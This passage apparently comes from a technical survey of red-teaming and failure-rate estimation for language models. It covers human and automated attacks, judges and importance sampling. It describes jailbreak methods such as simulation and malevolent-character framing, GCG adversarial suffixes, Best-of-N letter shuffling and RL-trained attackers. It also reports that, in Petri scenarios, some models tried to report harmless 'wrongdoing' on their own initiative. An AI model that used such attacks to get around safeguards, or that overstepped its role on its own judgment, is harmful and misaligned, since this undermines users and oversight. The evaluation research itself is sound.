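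None of these figures shows how severe the failures are or how many distinct kinds there are. In this invented example, the measures disagree about which of two systems is safer:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes in 1,000 attempts | 60 | 15 |
| Time to first success | 5 hours | 20 minutes |
| Distinct kinds of failure | 2 | 9 |
| Severe failures | 0 | 4 |

Attacks succeed less often against system B, but system A is better on every other measure. This could happen if A resists attacks until somebody discovers a trick that reliably produces mild insults, while B has many unrelated weaknesses that are each hard to exploit repeatedly.

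Rankings change in practice too. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks, collected from all the models, against every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the easiest target in the competition, but in the rerun it failed on 45 percent of the attacks, less often than Qwen3 VL 235B (53 percent) and Nova 1 Premier (51 percent).

The judge can also make two models appear to differ when they fail equally often. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail half the time, and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on each. If the judge's errors are mostly missed failures on the first system and mostly false alarms on the second, the measured failure rates can be 46 and 60 percent.

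### Repetition, skill and pay

Attackers who find a prompt that works have good reason to reuse it with small changes. Some of Anthropic's workers used a fill-in-the-blank request for insults, which let them produce many attacks with little thought. In Dziemian and colleagues' data, one participant wrote 63 nearly identical successful attacks, all presenting the conversation as a simulation. This template worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on 9 models. The organisers removed exact duplicates but counted near-copies, so the attack success rate against a model partly reflects how often people reused a known trick.

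Repetition also makes the rates less certain than they look. The 95 percent interval for attacks on tool-using agents, 4.68 to 4.96 percent, is about as wide as independent attempts would produce, but many attempts came from the same people and templates.

Attackers also differ greatly in skill and persistence. About 50 of Anthropic's 324 workers made roughly 80 percent of the attacks. In the 2025 challenge, the top five competitors each had 924 "unique breaks". That is 21 times 44, so they had apparently succeeded on all 44 behaviours for 21 of the 22 models.

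Because of these differences, the success rate depends on who takes part. Suppose 10 experts make 1,000 attempts each and succeed 10 percent of the time. Then 190 beginners join, making 100 attempts each and succeeding 0.5 percent of the time. The overall rate falls from 10 percent to 3.8 percent, although the model is no safer.

Even a large red team can leave whole areas untested. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that asked for harmful code, although their models had been trained on code. *STAR* (2024) notes that most red-teaming is done in English and that red teams often lack demographic diversity, which affects both the attacks they try and what they judge to be harmful.

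The way red-teamers are paid also affects what they find. Pay per conversation rewards speed, and Ganguli and colleagues link the template attacks to this incentive. Pay per success rewards the easiest output that the judge will accept, so people will tend to submit borderline failures rather than severe ones unless severe ones earn more. Gray Swan gave prizes for distinct breaks and for being the first to break a given model on a given behaviour, which reduces the reward for repetition. *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes how Microsoft's contest gave bonus points for early solutions and for levels that few teams solved. These rules encourage variety and difficulty, but neither contest paid more for a worse failure, and the organisers determined how serious the failures could be when they chose the targets.

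The wording of the task instructions may also matter. Feffer and colleagues wrote 45 versions of instructions from five real human red-teaming exercises, gave them to an AI attacker and ran 22,500 attacks. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm and less often when they explicitly defined it. With only five original texts, it is hard to separate the effects of these features from those of other differences between the texts, and people might respond differently than the AI did.

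### Inventing a new kind of attack

A few of Anthropic's staff also attacked the models informally and found that the RLHF model would produce harmful text when asked to play a malevolent character. This kind of attack was missing from the 38,961 that hundreds of paid workers had contributed to the dataset.

Human red-teamers can use ideas from outside computing. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), a study of people who attack language models, groups their strategies into families based on language, rhetoric, fiction, imagined worlds and trickery. It notes that many successful attacks resemble ways of manipulating people. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues say that human attackers consistently outperform automated methods in evaluations of leading models, especially when a defence changes or depends on context.

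A new method that defeats a strong model can also work on many others. Dziemian and colleagues selected 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, and these worked between 44 and 81 percent of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B never worked on Opus.

### From a red team's success rate to a failure rate

A successful attack proves that a particular input can make the model fail, which sets a lower bound on the worst-case risk. That bound may be low if the attacker succeeded only once. Someone who tries 1,000 prompts, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a failure, should expect about one success, and the prompt that succeeded will almost certainly not work when retried. Competition attacks were more reliable than that, but when Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, many no longer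 worked.

The success rate of a whole exercise averages the elicitation probability over the inputs that attackers chose instead of the deployment distribution. If a share $q$ of real inputs are attacks, the failure rate is

$$F = q\,a + (1-q)\,b$$

where $a$ is the failure rate on attacks and $b$ is the failure rate on everything else. A red team provides, at best, an estimate of $a$. It provides no estimate of $q$, and changing $q$ can have an enormous effect. With $a$ at 0.5 percent, attacks add 50 failures per million inputs if one input in 100 is an attack, but only 0.05 if one in 100,000 is.

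Even the estimate of $a$ is doubtful, because real attackers differ from competition participants in their skills, goals and information. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to a single injection, since participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. But the rates include beginners' attempts and failed experiments, so a skilled attacker with the same information could succeed more often.

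For most models the larger gap is $b$, which a red team does not measure. Suppose one message in 100,000 is an attack. Model X fails on 8 percent of attacks and on one ordinary message in a million, so it fails 1.8 times per million messages. Model Y fails on 0.5 percent of attacks but on one ordinary message in 10,000, so it fails about 100 times per million. A red team would rate Y as 16 times as resistant as X, but Y would fail more than 50 times as often in ordinary use.

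## Searching by algorithm: automated red-teaming

Human red-teamers are slow and expensive, while a program can write and test thousands of inputs in the time an expert needs to find one attack strategy. Automated red-teaming gives the attacker's job to an algorithm, usually one built around a second language model. Most systems run the same loop:

1. A generator proposes an input.
2. The target, which is the model under test, answers it.
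3. A judge, usually a classifier or another language model, scores the answer.
4. The algorithm uses the score to change what the generator proposes next.

If the generator draws inputs from a distribution $q$, the share of them that produce failures is its yield:

$$Y(q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[\,p(x)\,]$$

The yield has the same formula as the failure rate $F$, with $q$ in place of the deployment distribution $D$. Steering the generator means changing $q$ to raise the yield. Like a human red team's success rate, the yield is not an estimate of $F$. To estimate $F$ from the generator's inputs, a tester must weight each input by how likely it is in real use.

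### Ways to steer the generator

Plain sampling uses no feedback. The tester prompts a language model (the generator) for something like a list of questions, and sends the target model everything the generator writes. This is random sampling, but from the generator's output distribution instead of from real traffic.

In few-shot selection, the program puts a handful of earlier questions in the generator's prompt, favouring those that scored well, and the generator produces more like them. Supervised training instead adjusts the generator's parameters to make questions resembling the successful ones more probable.

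In reinforcement learning, the generator writes a question, the judge's score for the target's answer serves as a reward, and training makes high-scoring questions more likely. The cycle repeats with new questions each time. Without some restraint, the generator would end up repeating itself, because $Y(q)$ is highest when $q$ puts all its probability on the one input with the highest elicitation probability. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original generator $q_0$, which wrote varied and natural text:

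$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[\,p(x)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_0)$$

The KL divergence measures how far $q$ has moved from $q_0$, and a larger $\beta$ penalizes that movement more. The ideal solution multiplies each input's original probability by $e^{p(x)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If 3.7 percent of the original questions always cause a failure and the rest never do, the ideal yield is about 9 percent with $\beta = 1$, 22 percent with $\beta = 0.5$ and 85 percent with $\beta = 0.2$.

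Gradient-guided search works on individual tokens and needs access to the target's parameters. The tester fixes a harmful request $x$ and the opening words $t$ of a compliant answer, such as "Sure, here is", then looks for a string $s$ to add to the request that makes those words as probable as possible:

$$\max_{s}\; \log \pi(t \mid x, s)$$

Tokens can't change by small amounts, so the algorithm uses the gradient of this objective to estimate which replacement tokens would help. It tries a batch of replacements, keeps the best and repeats. The best-known version, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), dates from 2023. In a search for a trigger phrase, the gradient can show that a partly correct phrase is getting closer to the right one, a hint the search otherwise lacks.

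The resulting strings are usually gibberish. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, consider such attacks useful for finding the limits of a model's robustness but unlike anything people would write. They also note that strings found on open models sometimes work on commercial ones, so an attacker doesn't always need the target model's parameters.

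### Four methods against one chatbot

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) compared the first four methods on one target, a chatbot DeepMind built from its 280-billion-parameter model Gopher. A separately prompted copy of Gopher wrote the questions. A 1.4-billion-parameter Gopher model, trained to recognise offensive replies in conversation, judged the chatbot's answers.

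For plain sampling, they prompted the generator with "List of questions to ask someone" and collected 500,000 distinct questions. The chatbot gave offensive replies to 18,444 of them, or 3.7 percent. They drew the few-shot examples and the supervised training data from these questions and their scores, then started reinforcement learning from the supervised model. The table also includes questions that paid human adversaries wrote for an earlier dataset. Wording overlap is the Self-BLEU score, which compares each question with its closest match in a sample of 1,000, so a higher score means less variety.

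| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Wording overlap | Distinct three-word sequences | Offensive questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% | 2.3% |
| Few-shot selection | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Supervised training | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% | 9.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, strong penalty | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% | 13.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, medium penalty | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% | 19.5% |
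| Reinforcement learning, weak penalty | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% | 18.9% |
| Human adversaries | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% | 35.6% |

Plain sampling needed about 27 questions per offensive reply, while reinforcement learning with the weakest penalty needed between two and three. However, 78 percent of the questions from the reinforcement-learning generator contained the word "invisible". The chatbot tended to answer badly when asked what it would do if nobody could see it, and the generator had learned to keep producing questions of that kind.

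With the strong penalty, reinforcement learning slightly outperformed the human questions at a similar level of variety. This is an imperfect comparison of people and algorithms, because the people wrote their questions for other chatbots and never saw this one's replies. The two sources also found different things. The human dataset lacked 37 of the 100 noun phrases most likely to make a reply offensive, though half a million questions would be expected to include some phrases that a smaller collection missed. More than a third of the human questions were offensive, compared with 2.3 percent of those from plain sampling, so the machine-written questions were more useful for learning how the chatbot might insult someone who had been polite.

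Perez and colleagues also steered the generator by rewriting its prompt. When they asked it for questions about phone numbers, 3,206 of the chatbot's 100,000 replies contained a phone number. These included the numbers of real people and of a suicide hotline that the chatbot recommended in the wrong context. A similar set of questions about home addresses produced a single match, apparently invented, and they concluded that the chatbot was at low risk of giving out valid home addresses. That conclusion is reasonable for the kind of questions they generated, but someone who already knew part of an address, or who asked in another way, might have obtained a valid one.

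### Yield and diversity

High yield and high diversity serve different purposes. A developer who wants thousands of examples of a known weakness, perhaps to train the target against it, needs yield. A developer who wants to know what weaknesses exist needs variety. If each test has probability $q_j$ of producing failure type $j$, then $n$ independent tests will reveal on average

$$\sum_j \bigl[\,1-(1-q_j)^n\,\bigr]$$

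types. Take an invented target with 40 types of failure. Generator A has a yield of 4 percent, spread evenly over all of them. Generator B has a yield of 40 percent, but 39.9 points of that go to one type and the other 39 types share the remaining 0.1. In 1,000 tests, A should find about 40 failures of 25 types. B should find about 400 failures of two types.

The tension between yield and variety is not equally strong for every method. When Perez and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter generator, choosing few-shot examples with a strong preference for successful ones raised the yield from 4.3 to 13.4 percent, while wording overlap, as measured by Self-BLEU, hardly changed (33.7 compared with 32.5). But the share of questions that were themselves offensive, which Self-BLEU does not measure, rose from 4.8 to 36.1 percent.

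In *No Offense Taken*, Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku (2023) repeated the experiment with much smaller public models, using GPT-2 Large to attack the chatbot BlenderBot. Yield rose from 1.67 percent with plain sampling to 68.91 percent with reinforcement learning, while wording overlap rose from 37 to 59. One sexual word appeared in 83 percent of the best generator's lines.

The word was already common in the questions from few-shot selection, on which Srivastava and colleagues had trained the generator before reinforcement learning. When they started instead from a generator trained on the failures that plain sampling had found, reinforcement learning reached a yield of only 4.15 percent, with about as much variety as plain sampling. A search can only reinforce what it happens to try, and early luck with one subject largely determined where this search ended up.

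### Training attackers to vary their methods

In 2024, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI separated the choice of goal from the choice of attack. They first had a language model produce thousands of specific goals, each with a yes/no test for success. They then trained an attacker, a model about the size of GPT-3.5, to achieve these goals against GPT-4 Turbo. The attacker made a series of attempts at each goal and could see its earlier attempts and whether they had worked. Its reward was the product of several scores, including success and difference from earlier attempts, so a high score on one couldn't make up for a very low score on another.

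Two attacks on different subjects can still use the same trick, such as a request for a satirical newspaper column. The team therefore represented each attack as a list of numbers, removed the component that described its goal, and measured difference on what remained. They took this remainder as a rough measure of style. These are the results for attempts to obtain unsafe content, averaged over ten attempts per goal, with higher diversity scores meaning more variety:

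| Attacker | Success rate | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Single-step, with specific goals | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Multi-step | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Multi-step, rewarded for style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Multi-step training recovered more than half of the diversity that ordinary reinforcement learning had lost, but lowered success by about 10 points. Results varied a good deal between training runs, and the diversity scores didn't always match how varied the attacks looked to human readers. For example, an earlier method that rewards an attacker for novelty scored 0.08 on diversity, four times as high as ordinary reinforcement learning, but its attacks looked fairly uniform to people.

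Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained "investigator" models to find prompts that would make a target model give a particular answer. To make training data, which is easy to do, they gave the target ordinary prompts and recorded its answers. They trained the investigator to predict each prompt from its answer, then trained it further with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of outputs. The investigator wrote several prompts for one desired answer, and DPO favoured the prompt in each pair that made the target more likely to give that answer.

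Investigators trained with DPO often relied on a single trick, such as asking the target to repeat a sentence. The remedy was to train a series of investigators, each penalised for prompts that its predecessors would probably have written. This is a version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm from optimisation theory. On 50 harmful requests, with 25 attempts at each, the first investigator succeeded against Llama-3.1 8B on 98 percent. Later ones succeeded on 80 to 88 percent but used other approaches. A mixture of all of them also succeeded on 98 percent, with more varied prompts. Its entropy, a measure of how spread out the prompts are, was 2.08, compared with 0.30 for the first investigator.

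Some of the investigators' attacks also worked on other models, possibly because the investigators had learned from jailbreaks that people wrote. Attacks developed on Llama succeeded on 26 percent of the requests against Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the investigator was first trained on WildChat, a set of real conversations that may include such jailbreaks. They succeeded on none when it was first trained on synthetic conversations instead. The choice of data made no difference against Llama itself.

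### Deciding where to search next

Other systems learn which subjects deserve more tests, without changing the generator's parameters. They need some exploration, because a system that always returns to the most productive subject may never find a better one, but testing all subjects equally wastes effort on those that yield few or no failures.

Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-as-Search*, applied this idea to assistants that answer questions about meetings. Their searcher looks for ordinary questions that the assistant answers wrongly or incompletely. A planner chooses the kind of reasoning to test, such as working out who said what or listing every decision. A second model turns the plan into a natural question about the transcript. To help the planner choose, the system gives each kind of reasoning $d$ a score

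$$\hat{\mu}_d + \sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{k_d}}$$

where $\hat{\mu}_d$ is its success rate so far (near-misses count half), $k_d$ is the number of tests it has had and $N$ is the total number of tests. The second term is large for anything the system has seldom tried.

With 200 questions per meeting, the full system found failures in 7.1 percent of its tests, while a version that chose the kind of reasoning at random found them in 2.9 percent. The headline claim of 2.5 times as many failures comes from this comparison. A language model still wrote and checked each question in the random version, so the questions were not a sample of what people ask their meeting assistants. The random version was also a rather weak baseline, since simply asking a model to write all 200 questions at once gave a failure rate of 4.5 percent. The full system's rate was about 1.6 times that.

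The benefit of the full search also depends on whether the tester is limited by time or by computation. The full search took 34.5 minutes per run and the random version 14.6, but both found about 0.4 failures a minute, while the single batch of questions found about 1.5. The full search used the least computation per failure, at 2.14 million tokens, compared with 3.93 million for the single batch and 5.27 million for the random version. Khairy and colleagues found little detectable benefit from the scoring formula itself. The rate without it was 6.2 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the gain came from a planner that could reason over the history.

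*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) makes the same choice with a different rule, called Thompson sampling. CART, short for Closed-Loop Adaptive Red Teaming, divides its tests into 12 categories of risk. For each category, with $f$ failures in $n$ tests so far, it draws a random number from the distribution $\mathrm{Beta}(f+1,\, n-f+1)$, which represents the plausible values of that category's yield. It then tests the category with the highest draw. Suppose one category has produced 3 failures in 10 tests. An untested category will get a higher draw two times out of three, because all values of its yield are still equally plausible. If it then goes 20 tests without a failure, it will get the higher draw only about once in 100 times.

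In one run of 99 tests, the first 12 covered every category and found no problems. The thirteenth found a problem with false claims that spread through a chain of reasoning, and from then on 67 percent of the tests went to the two weakest categories. To avoid repeating tests, CART shows its generator short descriptions of the 12 latest and 5 most serious tests and requires the next one to differ in respects such as role, language or format. An old attack can return once its description is no longer shown.

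Zhang and colleagues found more failures with CART than with unchanged benchmark prompts for every target they could compare, although they give no confidence intervals. The size of the increase depended heavily on which model wrote the tests. With Kimi K2.6 as the target, the average failure rate across seven judges was 57.8 percent when GPT-5.5 wrote the tests and 12.7 percent when Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did. The unchanged prompts gave failure rates between 0 and 5.5 percent.

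### Auditing agents

The systems above mostly test one reply at a time, but automated auditing agents can conduct a whole investigation, including long conversations and simulated tool use. Anthropic released Petri, one of the best known, as open-source software in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences of ordinary language. An auditor model then plays the user, invents the output of any tools the target model calls, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A judge model scores the transcripts for behaviours such as deception and flattery, so people can read the worst cases first.

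Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models with 111 such descriptions. In one set of scenarios, the target model worked inside an organisation and came across evidence of wrongdoing. Some models tried to report it even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Replaying ordinary chats would have been unlikely to reveal this, because few users give a chatbot an email account and incriminating documents.

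This freedom makes the scenarios less realistic. The auditor invents the organisation, its files and its staff as it goes along, and a capable target may notice that they are made up. Since nobody knows how often such situations will arise in real use, the share of scenarios that go wrong is again a yield and not a failure rate. The written descriptions also determine what Petri looks for, so, like a human red team, it depends on somebody having thought of the right kind of problem.

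### Exploiting the judge

An automated search looks for whatever its judge rewards, including the judge's mistakes. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the generator's inputs leads to a real failure, and another 1 in 1,000 leads to a harmless answer that the judge wrongly flags. With plain sampling, half of the flags will be false. A search is rewarded equally for both groups, so it will favour whichever is easier to reproduce. If that is the second group, almost every flag may be false, even though the judge is right on 99.9 percent of the original inputs.

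When the judge gives a false negative, a search gets no reward for that failure and moves away from it, so the records may never contain many examples. In a random sample, the missed failure is still in the records, and a person or a better judge may find it later.

OpenAI's experiment shows that an automated attacker can score well without finding the failures it was assigned to find. The headline success rates came from a general moderation classifier, which flags unsafe content of any kind. Beutel and colleagues also checked whether the attackers had achieved their specific goals. Ordinary reinforcement learning had a 96 percent success rate on the classifier but achieved none of these goals, which is perhaps unsurprising because its reward did not depend on them. The multi-step attackers were rewarded for the assigned goal, but achieved it only 3 percent of the time. They had learned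 to provoke unsafe answers of any kind, which was easier. In a second task, where success was measured only by a test for the specific goal, multi-step attackers succeeded 42 percent of the time.

Li and colleagues had a similar problem when they rewarded compliant opening words. A target can begin with "Sure, here is" and continue with something harmless, so they added a second judge to check whether the whole answer was harmful. Their search for false beliefs has a weakness that is harder to fix. The investigator tried to make the target endorse the idea that a vampire's bite turns its victim into a vampire. It wrote a first-person account of being bitten, and the target replied by describing an enzyme that rewrites the victim's blood. The judge has to count this reply as a false statement about the world, but most readers would probably say the target was playing along with a story. The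 judge in that experiment was also the same model as the target, Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, so it might make the same factual errors.

Khairy and colleagues give their judge the transcript, the question and the answer, but not the planner's hypothesis about what would go wrong. This should make it less likely to report a fault just because the planner predicted it. On a separate set of 90 answers, 85 percent of the judge's flags were correct, and it caught 81 percent of the failures. Many of those answers were deliberately poor, so its flags are probably less reliable in a search where more than 90 percent of answers are acceptable.

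CART's developers had each of seven models judge tests from each of seven attackers. When GPT-5.5 attacked Kimi, the failure rate was 27.7 percent with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge and 77.0 percent with Gemini. Yet when six models reviewed 282 verdicts from another run, 98.9 percent of their reviews matched the original verdicts. The judges may have scored most answers the same way but steered the search towards different weaknesses, because each verdict influences the next test. Or GPT-5.5's tests may have produced more borderline answers than the reviewed run. Having every judge score the same GPT-5.5 transcripts would distinguish between these explanations, but Zhang and colleagues do not report such a test.

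Human review remains the most direct remedy for an unreliable classifier. Perez and colleagues recommend using such a classifier only to pick out candidates, then having people or other classifiers confirm them. This is manageable for the few hundred answers a typical search flags, as long as someone also reads a fair sample of the unflagged ones.

### Repeated sampling as a search

A tester can also search without steering, by sending the same input until an answer fails. Angell and colleagues used this method to get Llama-3.1-8B to answer most of their harmful requests at least once, without clever wording. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, the tester has to vary the input instead, and crude changes can be enough. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that resends a request, shuffling letters and changing capitals at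 random each time. With 10,000 variations per request, it succeeded on 89 percent of requests against GPT-4o and 78 percent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Across a set of requests, success usually grows much more slowly than it would if every request were equally hard, because the easy requests fall first. Imagine that half of a set have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10 and the other half 1 in 10,000. After 100 tries, nearly all of the first half and 1 percent of the second will have failed at least once, for a total of about 50 percent. Another 9,900 tries bring the total to only 82 percent. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, the success rate $S$ after $N$ tries roughly followed a power law,

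$$-\log S(N) \approx a\,N^{-b}$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ that depend on the model. On such a curve, success keeps creeping upwards over several orders of magnitude and never quite levels off.

The investigators that Li and colleagues trained also had trouble with hard cases. Given 25 tries, each of three investigators made the target endorse between 84 and 85 percent of a list of common misconceptions. Together they covered 93 percent, but they would have covered 99.6 percent if their misses had been independent. The extra 50 tries helped, but the investigators tended to fail on the same misconceptions.

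With enough tries, differences between attackers disappear from the results. When Beutel and colleagues counted only the best of ten attempts at each goal, ordinary and multi-step reinforcement learning both reached 100 percent success, even though only one of the two attackers was repeating itself.

A fair test of a steered search against repeated sampling would therefore allow both methods the same number of answers from the target model. Suppose the target fails on a request once in 1,000 tries. Repeated sampling needs 1,000 answers on average to find a failure. A search that uses 200 answers to find a new wording that fails half the time needs about 202, and the new wording will keep producing failures. If no wording fails more often than 1 in 1,000, the search has no advantage over repeated sampling.

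## Estimating failures too rare to sample

If a failure occurs at most once in a million answers, neither a search nor a random sample of ordinary size can show how common it is. Researchers have developed three ways to estimate its frequency. They can measure how close ordinary prompts come to causing a failure and extend the trend. They can draw test cases from a distribution in which failures are common, then correct the estimate for the change in distribution. They can also break the route to a failure into steps that are each likely enough to observe.

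### Extending a trend from a small test

A tester who can read the model's token probabilities can calculate the chance of a particular harmful answer without waiting for it to appear. A single pass through the model gives the probability of each token in the answer, and multiplying these gives the chance of that exact answer, even if it is one in a trillion.

Jones and colleagues use these elicitation probabilities to forecast the worst prompt in a large batch from a small one. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds. The largest value among $n$ random prompts should then be somewhere near $Q(n)$. The forecast takes four steps:

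1. Measure the elicitation probability $p$ of each prompt in a small test.
2. Convert each one to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of $1/n$, read off the score and convert it back to a probability.

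A straight line on these scales means that $-\log Q(n)$ shrinks as a power of $n$:

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

In an invented example, suppose the top prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the top prompt in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and on a straight line it shrinks by another third with every further factor of ten:

| Prompts | Largest elicitation probability | |
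|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | forecast |

A developer who saw only the first two rows might think the model is safe. The forecast is also sensitive to individual prompts. If the top prompt in 1,000 had an elicitation probability of 1 in 32,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would drop from 1 in 60 to about 1 in 340. The real method fits a line to ten points, but ten unusual prompts can still change its slope.

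Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, is the reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many draws follows one of three families of distributions, and the tail of one of them, the Gumbel family, is straight on these scales. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores belong to this family, by analogy with how a language model's error falls during training. The analogy is suggestive but not a proof.

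### How well the forecasts did

For the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. In most of the experiments, a failure meant producing one specific sentence containing harmful information, because its probability takes little compute to calculate. Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the largest elicitation probability among 90,000, and report that 86 percent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They report 72 percent for their broader set of worst-query forecasts, which used between 100 and 1,000 prompts.

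They compared the method with a log-normal fit, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary prompts determine its forecast for extreme ones. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast is off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Largest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set threshold, from 1,000 prompts | 0.8 | 4.0 |
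| Chance of at least one failure in a batch, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line underestimated the largest elicitation probability 34 percent of the time, and the log-normal fit did so 72 percent of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

The average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude seems high given that 72 percent of forecasts were within one order of magnitude. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the successful ones add at most 0.72 to the average, so the other 28 percent must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Most forecasts were still useful, but Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to be made.

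The method did better when the probabilities were larger. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, any answer containing a key term counted as a failure, so the probabilities were estimated by sampling 100 to 500 answers per prompt. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, and the forecasts were right 75 percent of the time about whether the largest elicitation probability would exceed one half. Another experiment used 100,000 system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to a model) to set up assistants for different jobs, and multiple-choice questions to test for behaviour such as seeking power. Where no test prompt had yet made the bad answer more likely than not, the average error was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the log-normal fit.

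Forecasts can also help an attacker or a red team decide how to spend a budget. In choosing between a cheap model and an expensive one to write attack prompts, following the forecasts led to the better choice 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79 percent of the time.

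These tests extend the trend by at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 prompts to a day of ChatGPT messages would mean extending it by more than six. The forecast also assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts and that the worst of them lie on the same curve. If one prompt in 100,000 contains a trigger unlike anything in the test, the ten highest scores will not reflect it.

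### Making failures common and weighting them down

Importance sampling works with actual failures instead of a trend. The tester draws cases from a proposal distribution $q$, chosen to produce failures often, and then corrects for having done so. Let $z$ be a test case, which may be an input, an output or both, and let $D(z)$ be its real probability. The failure rate is a sum over all cases, and multiplying and dividing by $q(z)$ leaves it unchanged:

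$$F = \sum_z D(z)\,c(z) = \sum_z q(z)\,\frac{D(z)}{q(z)}\,c(z)$$

The right-hand side is an average over draws from $q$, so $n$ such draws give the estimate

$$\hat F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(z_i)\,c(z_i), \qquad w(z) = \frac{D(z)}{q(z)}$$

The ratio $w$ is the importance weight, so a failure that the proposal distribution makes 1,000 times as likely counts as a thousandth of a failure. An automated attacker's yield is not corrected in this way.

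Suppose a failure has a real probability of one in a million and occurs 10 percent of the time under the proposal. If the proposal raises the probability of every failing case by the same factor, each failure has a weight of $0.000001/0.1 = 0.00001$. A test of 1,000 draws should contain about 100 failures, which gives

$$\hat F = \frac{100 \times 0.00001}{1{,}000} = 0.000001$$

The 95 percent interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.2 per million. Plain sampling would need about 110 million draws for the same precision.

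The best proposal would draw only failures, in proportion to their real probabilities. Every weight would then equal $F$, and a single draw would give the exact answer. But the tester would need to know $F$ to calculate those weights, so practical methods approximate this proposal.

### The failures that a proposal misses

If the example also had a second kind of failure, nine times as probable as the first, that the proposal never produces, the true rate would be ten in a million. The 1,000 draws would still contain about 100 failures with equal weights, so the estimate would still be one in a million, with the same narrow interval. Nothing in the data would show that the estimate is a tenth of the true rate. Repeating the test with fresh draws would give the same answer, which could make the tester more confident in it.

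Importance sampling is unbiased (its estimates average out to the true rate over many repetitions) only if the proposal has some chance of producing every failure that can really occur. A tiny chance satisfies this condition but hardly helps in practice. If the proposal produces the second kind of failure once in a million draws, that failure has a weight of 9. About 999 tests in 1,000 will miss it and give an estimate of one in a million, a tenth of the true rate. The remaining test will give an estimate of about 9,000 in a million, 900 times the true rate, which brings the average over all the tests up to the correct value.

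Drawing half of the cases from the real distribution and half from the proposal keeps every weight at or below 2, which makes the rare overestimate smaller. But a test of 1,000 draws still has less than a 0.5% chance of including the second kind of failure.

Testers often check the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, which is low when a few draws with large weights dominate the estimate. For the 100 failures in the example, it is 100, the highest possible value, whether or not the proposal misses a region. Testers can use it to detect uneven weights among the failures drawn, but not failures that the proposal never produced.

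Uneven weights are hard to avoid with text. Each token has a ratio between its probability under the real model and its probability under the proposal, and an answer's weight is the product of these ratios, so small differences compound. If the real model gives each of 100 tokens 1.1 times the probability that the proposal does, the answer's weight is about 14,000.

Importance sampling doesn't remove the judge's errors either. In the example, harmless cases make up 90 percent of the draws and have weights of about 1.1. One false alarm among them adds about 0.001 to the estimate, which is 1,000 times the true rate. But the tester can see which draws contribute most to the total and have a person read them.

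### Searching over inputs

Wu and Hilton tested importance sampling on transformers with one, two and four layers, which were small enough for them to measure the true probabilities by brute force. They defined eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Python tokens or of English words, and drew every token independently. They then estimated how often a particular token would become the model's most probable next token. For each kind of input and each model, they ran $2^{32}$ samples, about 4.3 billion, to find the true probabilities, and usually picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method then had about $2^{16}$ (65,536) calls to the model, too few for plain sampling to find most of these events even once.

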